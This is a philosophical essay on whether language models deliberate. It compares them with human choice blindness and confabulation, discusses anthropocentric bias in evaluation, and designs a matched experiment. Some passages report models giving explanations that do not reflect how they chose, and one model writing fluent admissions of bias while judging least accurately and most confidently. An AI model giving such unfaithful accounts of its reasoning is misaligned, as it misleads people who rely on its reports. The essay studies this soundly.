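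The case for requiring people to notice a swap is similar. Someone who chose a flat for its balcony should object when the letting agent hands her the keys to one without a balcony. She usually would, and Grassi and colleagues point out that we regularly notice when a restaurant brings the wrong order. In the laboratory, though, how often people report a swap depends on their memory, their trust in the experimenter and their willingness to speak up, none of which is the same as weighing the options.

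A man with a badly damaged memory may compare two soups and order the lentil because it is cheaper and comes with bread. He has deliberated even if, ten minutes later, he has no idea what he ordered and eats tomato soup without complaint when the waiter brings it. Conversely, a model that corrects a false statement about its choice may only be retrieving text it wrote earlier, whether or not it weighed anything before writing it.

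### Timing and awareness

Choices that people make for good reasons are often easy to predict, so an observer's ability to name a choice before the reasoning starts doesn't show that the reasoning came too late. Suppose a colleague knows that the woman with two job offers hates commuting, and hears that one office is forty minutes closer to her home. He can guess which job she will take before she has thought about it. She may then spend a week on the decision and take that job because of the shorter commute. People would fail a requirement that their choices be unpredictable, even without any evidence from brain scans, so a model can't be disqualified because some probes predict its choice before it writes its first word.

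Deliberation does not require being aware of deciding at the time, since the woman with the job offers deliberated even if she realised only hours later what she had decided. The requirement is still appealing because a decision that a person discovers only afterwards can seem like something that happened to her and not something she did. However, people's reports of when they decided are unreliable, and there is no accepted test of awareness for models. Claude models sometimes named an idea that a researcher had injected, but those experiments tested whether they could detect a change in their activations, not whether they were aware of deciding.

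A philosopher could require only that the agent consciously consider the options at some stage. People would meet this requirement, but nobody knows whether models would. The human evidence doesn't count against it, but adopting it means counting only conscious comparisons as deliberation. The dispute would then be about machine consciousness, and confabulation and early signals would have little to do with it.

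### Reasoning that can change the outcome

The definition requires that if a comparison produced the choice, a different comparison could have produced a different choice. The choice need not change often. For example, the house survey mattered to the couple who paid for it even though it found nothing wrong.

*Against Coercion* (2026) uses a related idea, weak reasons-responsiveness, from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent has it if, in at least one other scenario, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. The paper holds that this is enough for both human and artificial agents, and that current models arguably have some of it already.

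Responding to one reason in one scenario is not enough for deliberation. Someone who always buys the headphones on the right might take the other pair if a stranger offered her a thousand pounds to do so, but she still hasn't weighed price against noise. The requirement has to be that considerations relevant to the choice affect it more than irrelevant facts do.

The charity experiment suggests that people meet this requirement when a choice matters to them. The evidence about models is more mixed. Edits to the written reasoning often reversed chat models' answers, but an irrelevant sentence sometimes led a small model to choose a candidate it had rejected.

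This requirement is necessary but not sufficient, since the bank's printed scorecard also meets it. One difference between the scorecard and a deliberator is that the scorecard's result can depend only on facts that someone has already listed on it.

### Standing by a reason and correcting it

Peters's argument suggests a requirement that people who give a reason for a decision stand by that reason afterwards or explain why they have dropped it. If a man turns down a flat because it has no lift, and the next day rents a fifth-floor flat in another building with no lift, he doesn't seem to have meant what he said.

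It is uncertain how well people do this when they face new options. Models carry information from one conversation to the next only if someone supplies it.

Admitting a mistake is also different from correcting it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge which answer a 17-year-old had written, then told them which it was and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. In 68 of 114 sessions it used the word "stereotype" or a related word, for instance when it admitted treating enthusiasm about sport as a sign of youth. Yet in the sessions where the models judged blind, it was the least accurate of the six and expressed the most confidence. Every session started afresh, so this doesn't show that the model failed to learn from its admissions, but it does suggest that a fluent account of a bias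 is no sign of better judgement.

The man who forgot his soup shows that a single act can count as deliberation without any follow-up. An agent that deliberates regularly should still apply similar considerations to similar choices, if it has access to them, and give up reasons that turn out to be bad. Defenders of the self-regulation view could reasonably require this of an agent they want to cooperate with and still accept that a forgetful person can deliberate.

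### Comparing machines with people who don't exist

Some of these requirements are tempting because they describe how we like to think we decide. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for this mistake, which he found in debates about animal minds. The term combines anthropocentrism, which treats human ability as the standard, with confabulation about how impressive that ability is.

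His main example is the debate over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Some sceptics said they don't, because a genuine theory of mind would let them reason about mental states in all sorts of situations. One of them, Daniel Povinelli, conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday interactions either. A definition this strict separates people neatly from chimpanzees but captures little of how people usually think. Critics who require models to report their reasons accurately, or to be aware of the moment of decision, risk making the same mistake.

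As a remedy, Buckner proposes David Hume's rule that we should explain the same mental operation in the same way in people and animals. In practice, researchers should use the same criteria for both, give both comparable backgrounds, and be as sceptical of what people say about themselves as of what animals seem to do. Many experiments have not done this. In some, children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas.

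Buckner later applied the idea to neural networks. Image classifiers have to pick a label from a list, whereas people can normally say that a picture shows nothing. Classifiers sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, which looks absurd. But when researchers made people choose from a list too, the people predicted the classifier's labels with high accuracy.

He deliberately leaves language aside and discusses confabulation in asking whether human decisions are as opaque as a network's, so applying that discussion to deliberation goes beyond his argument. He may also be a little too pessimistic about people, since he relies partly on choice blindness, and some people who defended a swapped choice had probably noticed the swap.

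Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that it is a mistake to assume a failed test always shows a missing ability, because something else may have interfered. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

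Too little processing can also hide an ability. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds, without having written any reasoning. Its early answer understated its ability, much as a person's choice of flat would if they had only two seconds to make it.

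Their other mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it does the task differently from us. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but a model with a general method can, even if no person has ever added that way. On this view, a process that runs in parallel across thousands of activations could still be a comparison. Some might object that human thought is the only clear example we have. Millière and Rathkopf reply that we should use it to decide where to start looking, but that what we find doesn't have to match it.

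### When human failure excuses too much

The comparison with people can also make us too lenient. Suppose two men tell the police that a green getaway car was blue. One saw the robbery and misremembers the colour, while the other was at home and is making it up. Honest witnesses often get colours wrong, but that is no reason to think the second man saw anything. Similarly, a model that gives false explanations might not weigh reasons at all. We can't rule this out by pointing to similar mistakes in people, because we have other evidence that people weigh reasons.

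*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors, reading human tendencies into a model too easily and dismissing a capacity because it doesn't look human. Avoiding both requires some idea of what caused a failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that support different conclusions. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Models made what looks like the same sort of mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models still gave it when users rewrote the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. In both cases a familiar question seems to have triggered a learned answer.

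Models have also had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", which is easy for people. The likely cause is that a model receives the word in a few chunks rather than letter by letter. This has no close human counterpart, but it is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. A failure that people don't share therefore does not always count against the model. For deliberation, it matters whether the cause of a failure bypasses the comparison between options.

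### What we may attribute to a model

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism, the view that we may attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to chatbots as long as we mean something undemanding, such as an internal state that represents a fact and helps guide behaviour in the right way. They reject the common argument that a model can't be reasoning because it only predicts the next word. To predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model may have to solve a problem in logic.

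Grzankowski and colleagues list rational deliberation, along with consciousness and moral agency, among the states that may be much more demanding because they tend to depend on a richly integrated mind. They explain this for consciousness but not for deliberation. Their treatment of belief suggests another option, which is to define a lean form of deliberation and ask whether a model has it. For example, deliberation could be defined as comparing alternatives and choosing because of the comparison. A model that did this would deliberate in that sense but might still lack much of what deliberation involves for a person.

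Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that reasoning can be "purely behavioral". In their view, a model that imitates someone thinking aloud, corrects itself and reaches new conclusions is reasoning, even if it understands nothing. People also reason without understanding, as when a pupil divides fractions by turning one upside down without knowing why it works. Yet Kempt and Lavie consider machine reasoning fundamentally different from ours because it lacks common sense and a connection to the world, which makes it brittle.

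Their criterion is inadequate for deliberation, because a model could imitate deliberation perfectly without its reasoning producing its choice. For example, it could write a flawless comparison of two flats and then pick whichever came first in the prompt. Their point about brittleness is more relevant. If a model took account of a consideration only when the wording was familiar, we would have good reason to doubt that it was weighing the consideration at all.

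### A matched experiment

Existing studies tested people and models under different conditions, so they can't show whether the two fail alike. A fairer experiment would give both the same task. Participants would read six facts about each of two flats, then choose one for a nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day. People could take as long as they liked, and the model could write out its reasoning before choosing. Half the participants would then explain their choice.

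To test for weighing, the researchers would change one fact. Flat A would be above a bookshop in the original version, a drum school open from nine to five in the second, and a stationery shop in the third. Each person, and each conversation with the model, would get only one version. Suppose 70% of people choose flat A when it is above the bookshop, 30% when it is above the drum school and 66% when it is above the stationery shop. The relevant change then lowers the share choosing flat A by 40 percentage points, and the irrelevant one lowers it by 4. With 1,000 people reading each version, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points.

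A scorecard for flats might cover rent and distance, but probably not drum schools. As a further check, some participants would choose for a nurse who works days. If the drum school put them off just as much, they would probably be reacting to the idea of drums rather than to her need for sleep.

The same experiment could include swaps. Participants would see a transcript of their answer, without any private notes or chain of thought, followed by a summary that sometimes named the wrong flat. Beforehand, everyone would have read that summaries can contain mistakes and that they should point out any they find. A reply would count as detection only if it said that the summary named the wrong flat, and judges would not know whether a person or the model had written it. Wu gave models correct statements in the same wording as the false ones, and this experiment would need them too, because a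 participant who objected to everything would catch every error. Finally, everyone would say which flat they had first chosen and which they now preferred.

The visible transcript gives people and the model access to the earlier choice that is as equal as possible. If the researchers hid it, people would still remember something and the model would have nothing. If people corrected 80% of the wrong summaries and the model corrected 78%, the claim that they fail about equally often would look plausible. If the model corrected only 30%, human choice blindness would not excuse its failures. Neither result would show whether the model had weighed the flats.

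The next day, participants whose summary had been correct would reread their transcript and choose between two new flats. Suppose most of those who explained choosing flat A had mentioned the short walk to the hospital. If, among everyone who chose flat A, 75% of those who had explained their choice picked the new flat nearer the hospital, compared with 60% of those who hadn't, explaining would have added 15 percentage points.

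The table gives invented results in percentage points, with people first and the model second.

| View that the result favours | Shift after the relevant change | Shift after the irrelevant change | Effect of having explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-standard | 40 and 38 | 4 and 3 | 15 and 14 |
| Stricter-standard | 40 and 38 | 4 and 25 | 15 and 14 |
| Self-regulation | 40 and 38 | 4 and 3 | 15 and 1 |
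| Sceptical, in its radical form | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 1 and 2 |

No experiment can settle what we ought to ask of machines, so experiments can support the stricter-standard view only indirectly. But if the model reacted to the drum school as people do and also changed a quarter of its choices because of a stationery shop, Hill would have good evidence that similar explanations can come from different processes. The modest sceptic would expect the relevant change to cause large shifts in both people's and the model's choices, but would expect the facts they mentioned to seldom be the ones that had changed their choices.

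Holding a thousand conversations with one model is more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people, so the researchers would need several models and many pairs of flats before drawing conclusions about models in general.

They might also find that the drum school shifted people's choices by 40 points and the models' by only 3. They would then have to check that the models had understood the task and had enough room to reason. If the gap remained, it would be much better evidence that models don't deliberate about such choices than any number of invented reasons or early signals, and it wouldn't rely on a requirement that people also fail to meet.
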